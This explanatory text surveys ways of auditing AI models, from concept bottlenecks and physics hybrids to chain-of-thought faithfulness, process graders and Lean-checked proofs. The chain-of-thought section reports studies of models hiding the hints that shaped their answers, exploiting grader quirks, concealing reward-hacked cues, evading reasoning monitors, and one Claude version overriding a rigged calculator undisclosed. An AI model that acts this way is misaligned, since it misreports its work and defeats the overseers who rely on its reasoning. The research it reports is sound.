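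The first stage might output 0.91 for "high grade" when the cancer has probably not spread and 0.97 when it has. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second stage can use the difference between them. A doctor who corrected the grade would also unknowingly change the information about spread that the second stage receives.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified simple pictures of shapes. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers put in the true concept values, one model was unaffected. The other, which was trained with a tenth of the weight on concepts, was 67 percentage points less accurate than a second stage trained on the true concepts could be. A drop like this is clear evidence of leakage, but the lack of one proves little, because some designs leak and still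 respond well to corrections.

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. For concept i,

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y before the concept is known, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true label removes 20% of the uncertainty and the predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. This measure, averaged over concepts, correlated with the harm done by corrections on all eight data sets tested, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

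A model can have low leakage without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, ECBM. ECBM's leakage is so low because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses the concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the shuffled-label test to concepts. The researchers gave each training image the concept labels of another image and retrained the models. A model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way, which is called leakage. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

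The surest remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no and train the stages independently. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that such "hard" bottlenecks had almost no leakage, but their loss of accuracy ranged from negligible to disastrous.

| Images | Yes-or-no concepts | Continuous scores | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
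| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet, in the last row, has only 40 concepts for 158 kinds of object, and a classifier given the true value of every concept would be right only about 12% of the time. The models with continuous scores were right more than 70% of the time, so most of their success must have come from information that the concept labels do not contain, even though they predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy.

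Even a score that doesn't leak may not come from the right part of the image. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures in which one attribute, such as wing colour, had been changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because they had memorised the attributes of each species. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network can identify the species first and derive the attribute scores from it, even though those scores are supposed to be intermediate steps towards identifying the species.

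Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In one experiment, a model restricted to 22 of the bird attributes identified 48% of the birds. Another model, which had 500 unnamed activations alongside those attributes, identified 73% and predicted the attributes about as well as the first. It also responded properly to corrections, because its training penalized wrong answers when all the attributes were set to their true values.

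This is a good argument for a birdwatcher, who gets a better answer and can still correct the wing colour, but it helps an auditor less. The second model gets its extra 25 points from unnamed numbers, so it can give a wrong answer when all 22 concepts are right, and the auditor would have nothing further to check. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either if the list of concepts is incomplete. That is true, but its errors are easier to locate, because anyone can see that the 22 concepts don't distinguish the two species.

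### A beam network with a bending moment

The beam network could have the same structure. Its first stage would predict the peak bending moment, M, and its second would calculate the stress with the ordinary formula, M divided by the section modulus. The engineer could then compare the predicted moment with the 45 kNm worked out by hand. If the load had been mistyped as 1 kN/m, the predicted moment would be 4.5 kNm, and the engineer would notice the difference.

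Leakage is possible here too. Suppose the network also takes each beam's age as an input, and rust has reduced one beam's section modulus from the catalogue value of 300 cm³ to 270 cm³. The real stress is then 167 MPa, but the formula still uses 300 cm³. The network's prediction depends on how its developers trained it.

| | Moment | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Real beam | 45 kNm | 167 MPa |
| Network trained on measured stress only | 50 kNm | 167 MPa |
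| Network trained on correct moments | 45 kNm | 150 MPa |

The first network predicts the right stress by overestimating the moment to compensate for rust. The engineer can detect this from a single beam, since statics gives a moment of 45 kNm whatever the condition of the steel. The second network predicts the wrong stress, but a strain gauge on the beam would reveal the error, and since the moment is correct, the engineer would know to check the section modulus. The second network is better for auditing, although the first predicts stress more accurately.

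### Laws that a model must obey and laws it is encouraged to obey

A hybrid model combines known equations with a learned part. Developers can build a physical law into one by penalising violations of the law during training or by making violations impossible. *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods physics-informed loss functions and hard constraints.

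Consider a network that predicts the beam's two support reactions, R₁ and R₂, which must add up to 60 kN. The load cells in the training data read slightly high, at 31 kN each. With a penalty, training minimises

(R₁ − 31)² + (R₂ − 31)² + λ(R₁ + R₂ − 60)².

If λ is 1, the best compromise is 30.33 kN at each end, or 60.67 kN in total. Raising λ to 10 lowers the total to 60.10 kN, but no finite λ makes it exactly 60. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so the error may be larger for an unusual beam.

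To enforce the law exactly, the developer has the network predict only the left support's share of the load, s, and calculates R₁ = 60s and R₂ = 60(1 − s). The reactions then total 60 kN for every input, including absurd ones. But a network that wrongly gave the left support two thirds of the load would return 40 and 20 kN, which also total 60 kN, so the engineer needs another check, such as the symmetry of the beam. If the developer used a penalty instead, a large imbalance would still be a useful warning.

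### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere from Google, is one of the most thoroughly tested hybrids. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describe how it works. Its state consists of seven named variables, which represent wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour and the ice and liquid water in clouds. At each step, a conventional solver calculates how the laws of motion and heat change them, and a network adds the effects of clouds, sunlight, rain and small-scale turbulence:

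change in state = (change from the equations) + (change from the network).

The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, and the model usually updates the network's contribution every 30 minutes. To train the network, the developers ran the whole model for up to five days of simulated weather, compared the result with ERA5, and adjusted the weights by tracing the error back through hundreds of simulation steps.

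This gives a modeller more to inspect than GraphCast does. If the air over a city becomes 3 K too warm, the modeller can print the two terms separately and see whether the heat came from moving air or from the network. A conventional model would also separate heating by sunlight from heating by condensing water, but the network outputs only a total. Because the network was trained only to make the resulting forecast accurate, it may also be partly compensating for errors in the solver, much as the tuned parts of a climate model do.

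The separation also makes it possible to account for water. If the network's term removes 8 mm of water from a column, that water must have reached the ground, so rainfall exceeds evaporation by 8 mm. The first version could not separate the two. In a later version, described in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), a network predicts the rain and the model calculates evaporation from the water budget. If the network predicts 9 mm of rain, evaporation has to be 1 mm. If the true rainfall was 11 mm, both figures are 2 mm too low, but the budget still balances. A prediction of 6 mm would be easier to recognize as wrong, because evaporation would be −2 mm, which would mean an implausibly heavy dew.

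Keeping the equations did not make the forecasts worse. Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM and GraphCast were the most accurate of the models they compared for forecasts one to three days ahead. A version of NeuralGCM that produces many forecasts at once was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based equivalent for almost every variable up to 15 days ahead. In *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, Yuval (2026) reports that the later version's average rainfall error over several years was 40% smaller than leading climate models', though its 280 km grid is too coarse for everyday forecasting.

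Long simulations were less reliable at first, with only 22 of 37 runs lasting the full 40 years. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) used a version that holds global average surface pressure fixed, and all 37 of its runs were stable from 1980 to 2023. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so this constraint stops the simulated atmosphere from gradually gaining or losing mass, a drift that occurs in GraphCast.

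The learned part of a hybrid model can still be unreliable in conditions it wasn't trained on, even when the rest of the model uses exact equations. When Kochkov and colleagues raised the model's sea surface temperature by 1 or 2 K, it showed some of the expected responses, but at 4 K it diverged from them. *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning-physics global atmosphere model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version's average response to uniform warming was similar to that of physics-based models. Eos' *Machine Learning Could Enhance Earth System Modeling* lists the remaining weaknesses, including how the model simulates the strength of storms outside the tropics and the warming of the stratosphere.

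Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that a model controlling critical equipment must obey physical laws and, as a separate requirement, detect its own errors. Such a model should either predict within a guaranteed tolerance or warn that it can't. NeuralGCM's equations partly enforce physical laws, but they don't signal when the sea has become too warm for the network to predict reliably.

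Other hybrids also learn parameters in the equations. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) describes an ocean model that fits key physical parameters to data and adds a network to correct what the equations miss. An oceanographer can compare a fitted parameter with its measured range, and a value outside that range would suggest that the parameter is compensating for an error elsewhere. Adding a learned component may also require recalibrating the rest of the model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that a learned component in the atmospheric model ICON-A improved the results only after modellers recalibrated it together with the existing components.

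### Rudin's case for readable models

A concept bottleneck still contains an opaque first stage, and a hybrid contains an opaque term. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions if they can. She reasons that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. A person refused bail, for example, can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

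Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, a readable model need not be less accurate on tables of data in which every column already means something, such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can easily see from these rules if a clerk has typed the wrong number of offences, an error that could go unnoticed in a secret formula with many inputs.

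Rudin also argues that when many models are equally accurate (a strong Rashomon effect), at least one of them is likely to be simple. This makes a readable model worth searching for, though the search may fail.

How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the type of data. For tables, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found in 2022 that collections of decision trees usually did better than neural networks on medium-sized data sets. Developers therefore often lose little accuracy by avoiding networks, although a collection of hundreds of trees is not readable either. For images, individual pixels have no meaning, so the loss depends on whether people can list the right concepts for the model to use. Accuracy did not fall on the knee images, where radiologists already grade arthritis by the listed features, but it fell by 67 percentage points on PartImageNet. For translating or writing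 text, nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a large neural network.

Rudin's group has tried to extend the approach to images with networks that explain a bird's identification by matching parts of the bird to parts of training photographs. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. But they compare parts by their latent representations, so they can match two patches that look nothing alike to a person.

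### Driving systems in separate parts or in one piece

Developers of driverless cars face the same choice. In a modular system, one program detects and tracks the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth controls the steering and brakes. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images into a path or steering commands. In 2016, Nvidia engineers demonstrated a simple end-to-end system that had learned to steer from recordings of human drivers.

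| | Modular | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| What the car detected | List of objects with types, positions and speeds | Camera images and activations |
| What it expected to happen | Predicted path of each object | Usually no separate record |
| What it decided | Chosen manoeuvre, often with the reason | Path or steering command |
| How to test a suspected cause | Correct one module's output and rerun the next | Change the images and rerun everything |

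Records from a modular driving system helped investigators from the engineering firm Exponent identify two separate faults after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. The investigators found that the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its rules then required the car to leave the lane. The system had also failed to classify or track the pedestrian's legs, although they were visible to a side camera. An end-to-end network might have made the same manoeuvre, but investigators could not have determined from its steering commands alone what it had mistaken the collision for.

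Modules also lose information, just as an incomplete list of concepts does. If the tracker passes on only a cyclist's position and speed, the planner can't respond to the cyclist looking over a shoulder. An end-to-end network can learn to use that cue without anyone specifying it, which is one reason developers have moved towards end-to-end designs.

Some systems train all their stages together as a single network but still have each stage produce output that people can read. UniAD, a self-driving research system from 2023, does this with stages for tracking, mapping, predicting movement and planning. The stages also pass unlabelled activations to one another, so the tracking stage's output could show a cyclist in the right place while the plan depended on something else. To check, an investigator would have to change the cyclist's position in the network's internal activations and see whether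 the car's planned path changed.

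## Written reasoning and machine-checked proofs as a record of steps

A language model asked for the peak stress in the beam can write out the reactions, the bending moment and the stress before it answers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and developers now train reasoning models to produce long ones. The steps look like an engineer's worksheet, with named quantities that anyone can check against statics. A reader may want to know both whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from the earlier ones, and whether the steps are faithful, meaning that they actually produced the answer.

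A chain of thought can be faithful but invalid. Suppose the model uses wL²/12 for the moment, which is the formula for a beam with rigidly held ends. It gets 30 kNm instead of 45 kNm, divides by the section modulus and answers 100 MPa. The written steps led to the answer, so the chain is faithful, and an engineer can find the mistake in the second line.

Written reasoning can also be valid but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Suppose the question comes with a note that a senior colleague already got 150 MPa. The model settles on 150 MPa because of the note, then writes a correct derivation. If the note had said 120 MPa, the model might have answered 120 MPa and written a plausible argument for that.

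For this beam, the engineer needs only validity, because a correct derivation from correct inputs establishes 150 MPa regardless of where the number first came from. Faithfulness matters when a reader wants to know how the model will behave on the next case, or can't check every step, as when a model weighs symptoms to reach a diagnosis.

### Grading each step

Developers can train a model by rewarding it only for right final answers, which is called outcome supervision. The drawback is that two mistakes may cancel and still earn the reward. In process supervision, a person or a second model grades each step instead. The second model is a process reward model, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes its grade for step t as

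p_t = PRM(question and earlier steps, step t),

where p_t is the estimated probability that the step is correct.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) is the best-known early test of grading a language model's written reasoning step by step. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a grader on the labels. The grader scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts at each problem gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

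Those two graders had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of supervision differed. Process supervision did better at every training-set size they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

A grader should look for the first error, because later steps are hard to judge in isolation. If the model fails to subtract the load on the left half of the beam, it calculates a moment of 90 kNm and, from that, a stress of 300 MPa. The stress is wrong even though the division is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the solution up to each step, instead of the step alone, so that everything after the first error counts as wrong. Finding that error is the same task as localisation in an engineering calculation.

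ProcessBench, a test that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, measures how well graders do this. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, it records how often a grader finds the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it passes a correct one, then combines the two rates, a and b, as

F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

A grader that finds 60% of the mistakes and passes 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.72, while one that passes every solution scores 0. In the original results, GPT-4o scored about 0.62 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about 0.88. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes Zheng and colleagues' further finding that the process reward models of the time did poorly on problems harder than those they were trained on. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

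More recent results depend heavily on the kind of error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) measured how often models preferred the correct proof when given one correct and one flawed proof, both written in a formal language.

| Flaw in the wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long-winded | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| Minimal change to a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 28% |
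| Justification in ordinary words | 52% | 40% | 34% |
| Forced mistake | 50% | 46% | 12% |
| Python code inserted | 72% | 38% | 100% |

CompassJudger, a model built to judge other models' work, always detected code in the wrong programming language but almost never detected errors in a long proof. It seems to have learned how proofs look better than how to check them. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per row, so differences of a few points mean little. The two general models date from late 2025, and their successors are much better at mathematics.

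Some errors are hard to see because every line is true. The formula wL²/12 and the arithmetic that follows can both be correct, but the formula assumes rigid ends, which this beam doesn't have. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs a grader to reject proofs for the same kind of fault, applying a theorem without checking its conditions.

A learned grader is also a neural network, so checking its grades raises the original problem again. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection and adds that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. When a model is booking a trip, for example, nobody may know whether opening a certain web page was a mistake until the booking succeeds or fails. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained against a grader can also learn to exploit its quirks and get higher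 scores without reasoning any better.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

Even a perfect grader would pass the derivation that the model wrote to justify its colleague's 150 MPa. Researchers test for that kind of failure by planting a cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind. The researchers recorded a model's answer and chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, then asked the question again with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the new chain of thought acknowledged it.

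The experiment used 12 models, 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 35,856 hinted runs. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, about 29%. Some of those switches may have happened by chance, because a model that is unsure of a question can answer differently when asked twice. In those cases, a chain of thought that omits the hint would not be hiding a cause of the answer. The check for acknowledgement was also automatic, and a chain of thought can mention a hint without stating that the hint determined the answer.

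Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) first reported the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to write short explanations. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

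Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for hints that a model arguably should not have used, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

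They also trained models in settings where a planted cue pointed to a wrong answer and the models were rewarded for giving it. The models learned to use the cue in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed that the cue determined nearly every answer.

These figures are for models now well over a year old, and newer ones may disclose more. The failure still occurs, though: the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its rigged calculator without disclosing it in its output.

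In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reply that a simple hint is an unfair test, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing down any reasoning or needing to mention the hint. If using the hint takes several steps of calculation and the task is hard enough, the model has to write those steps down. In their experiments, models could hide such reasoning from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed human-written instructions or repeated training against the monitor.

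This is a good reason to trust written reasoning more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It also suggests a direct test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. In the beam example, someone could change the written moment from 45 to 54 kNm. If the model then gives a stress of 180 MPa, it is using the written figure. If it still gives 150 MPa, it may have had the answer already, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

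Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on the written steps varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models often relied on them less. A model may not need written steps for a task that its predecessor could do only with them, as Anthropic has already found with Claude Mythos 5.2. The test therefore has to be repeated for each new model.

### Checking every inference in Lean

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof by fixed rules. Nobody then needs to trust a learned grader, and it no longer matters whether the steps describe how the author found the result. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, checks proofs this way.

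*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a short example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. On paper, the proof assumes A, then assumes B. Since A still holds, B implies A. In Lean, the proof is a small function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A. Lean checks that the function returns a proof of A, as the statement requires. If the function returned the proof of B by mistake, Lean would reject it and point to the line with the error.

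Longer proofs repeat this kind of check an enormous number of times, and every check goes through the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small component that Lean's users have to trust. The rest of the system, including any AI that helped to write the proof, doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

A computer can also check every line of a proof that is too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need five months to finish it. Checking a proof of this size may require a large computer. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the first reviewer's own machine ran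 out of memory, and the check was completed on one with 96 processor cores.

A result from November 2026 shows how much this changes the question of trust. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of the same n! products, except that some products in the determinant have minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant quick to calculate. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

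On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that Claude had found. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, it shows that any calculation of the permanent by additions and multiplications, even one that reuses earlier results freely, needs at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. A quick method would need at most n^k operations for some fixed k. Here the exponent keeps growing with n, though slowly, so it eventually exceeds any k. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

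Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, and Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, puts the Lean version at roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. No mathematician had checked the argument when it came out, but Lean certifies a proof to a standard well beyond what journals require, as Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Without that certificate, there would normally be reason to wait, perhaps for a year or more, before accepting the proof. The certificate is equally valid whether Claude found the argument by insight, by luck or after many failed attempts.

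A certified proof can still be hard to understand. In October 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof of another famous conjecture, on the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it. One specialist who had worked towards the conjecture for years could not follow the paper without AI help. Such a proof can be audited completely even though nobody can yet say why it works.

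### What still needs a person

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In the example, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every beam in a building sags less than 15 mm, but mistypes a condition so that the statement covers only beams that carry no load. Lean would accept the proof, but it would be worthless because it wouldn't cover any beam under load.

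The statement can also depend on a long chain of definitions. A company called Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and that an AI wrote the library containing them. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. For VP ≠ VNP, someone has to confirm that the Lean definitions of the permanent, a calculation and its size are the usual ones. A computer can't do this check, but it is far less work than reading 73,000 lines.

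Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is easy to see. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

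The paper and the code may also contain different proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions a result whose Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, so Lean has checked only the weaker bound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the theorem is stated correctly, the Lean proof still establishes it, but the written proof could contain an error, because Lean didn't check it. Like a chain of thought, the written proof is then a readable account that may not describe how the result was reached.

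The remaining risk is that the checker itself is wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

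Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Such cases appeared almost immediately, when an AI search found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The developers have proved one of them consistent, which rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz one in its checking rules. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and a compiler fault could still make the checker run incorrectly. A false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages, so for most theorems a misread statement is the more likely problem.

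### Why few engineering predictions can have a certificate

Lean could certify the beam calculation by checking a proof that if the beam equation holds, both ends are free to rotate, and the load, span, E and I have the given values, then the sag at mid-span is 28 mm. The proof would rule out any algebraic error.

But Lean would not have caught either of the typing errors. With the load entered as 1 kN/m, the sag is 2.8 mm, and Lean would certify that result just as readily. It also couldn't detect that someone had bolted the ends rigid. Lean can help with verification but can't replace validation, because a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and in engineering most of the doubt is about the assumptions.

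For many learned models, nobody can write down the statement that a proof would have to establish. The knee network's developers would like to prove that it gives a high probability for every X-ray of an arthritic knee, but there is no definition of an arthritic knee in terms of pixels. Mathematicians can prove limits on how much a network's output changes when its input changes by a set amount, but someone still has to decide whether an output within those limits is right. A forecast of Thursday's rain can't be proved correct either, because no set of axioms implies how much rain will fall.

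Software is the main exception, because its author can state exactly what it must do. An AI could write the control program for a chemical plant, along with a proof that the program never signals two particular valves to be open at once. Engineers could then rely on the program without knowing how the AI wrote it, but they would still have to test whether the valves close when signaled.

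## What testing can establish when the steps cannot be checked

An engineer who cannot follow a model's steps or prove its answers correct can still test it. If the knee network has graded thousands of X-rays correctly, a doctor may reasonably believe its next answer without knowing how the network reached it.

### Trusting a model for its record

The philosopher Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends this kind of trust with a theory called computational reliabilism. The argument has three premises.

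1. A person is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable system produced it.
2. A system is reliable if it tends to give true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, across an appropriate range of cases.
3. People can judge whether a system is reliable from evidence outside its internal workings.

If all three are true, the doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis without knowing what any activation means.

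Durán lists three kinds of evidence for the third premise. The first is technical performance, including accuracy and the handling of errors. The second is scientific practice, which concerns whether the model rests on concepts and theories that specialists accept. The third is social, such as whether other researchers replicate and criticise the results.

High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to show that a model is reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to pick out criminals from about 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, as it should. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which the shape of a face doesn't reveal.

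Durán compares a reliable model to a microscope, which people trust partly because its designers applied the laws of optics. But that reason depends on knowing how the instrument works, and there is no equivalent knowledge for neural networks. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, no widely accepted theory explains when these networks will do well on new data.

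One objection is that past reliability is weak evidence of reliability under new conditions. Durán partly anticipates this in the second premise by defining reliability as a tendency instead of a track record. But nobody can observe a tendency directly, and much of the evidence for it is the track record, which covers only past conditions. Grote and colleagues describe a narrower proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, in which a model needs to be reliable only for cases similar to the current one. This suits engineering better, though someone still has to decide which cases count as similar, and a network can give different answers for two images that look identical to a person.

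Grote and colleagues also object that expert approval and a history of successful use are good evidence only in a field with settled standards. Learned models can disrupt those standards. For instance, courts have no agreed view on how much a judge should rely on a computed risk score. The theory may therefore assume that the standards it was meant to supply already exist.

Durán acknowledges a further problem, raised by Humphreys, that a model can be right most of the time and still make rare, serious errors, and its record won't show where they came from.

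### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester tries n independent inputs without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still believable, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the same bound takes about 4.7 million tests.

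Aviation authorities typically want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. With hardware, engineers can instead combine the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two networks trained on the same data may well fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure rates would be unsafe.

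The tests also have to be independent. A thousand video frames from one drive along one street are closer to a single test than to a thousand. Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once if they want this kind of guarantee. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on the same 300 test cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 300. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes them all is 63%. The developer could then report that version's result, even though it passed by chance and is no more reliable than the others.

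The test inputs must also come from the conditions of use. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, note that developers usually split a single dataset into training and test parts. The two parts resemble each other, but this does not show that either resembles the conditions in which the model will operate. They propose specifying the test data in advance, for example as 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with a required level of performance for each.

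Suppose a driverless car's detector misses 2% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 0.1% otherwise. If rainy nights make up 10% of the tests, the overall miss rate is 0.29%. In a city where they make up half of all driving, it would be 1.05%, although the detector hasn't changed. A developer who had measured the miss rate in each condition separately could have predicted this. Measuring them separately takes more data, because getting 3,000 tests on rainy nights requires 30,000 tests overall if rainy nights remain 10% of the total. And if none of the tests included snow, the developer can't calculate the miss rate in snow from the results.

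Conditions can change in several ways. Grote and colleagues mention that some early symptoms of COVID-19 stopped being useful for prediction as the virus mutated. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when an epidemic model leads a government to impose a lockdown. A model may have relied on something that holds only in the test data, such as notes in the margins of medical images. Someone may also have altered the input to fool the model.

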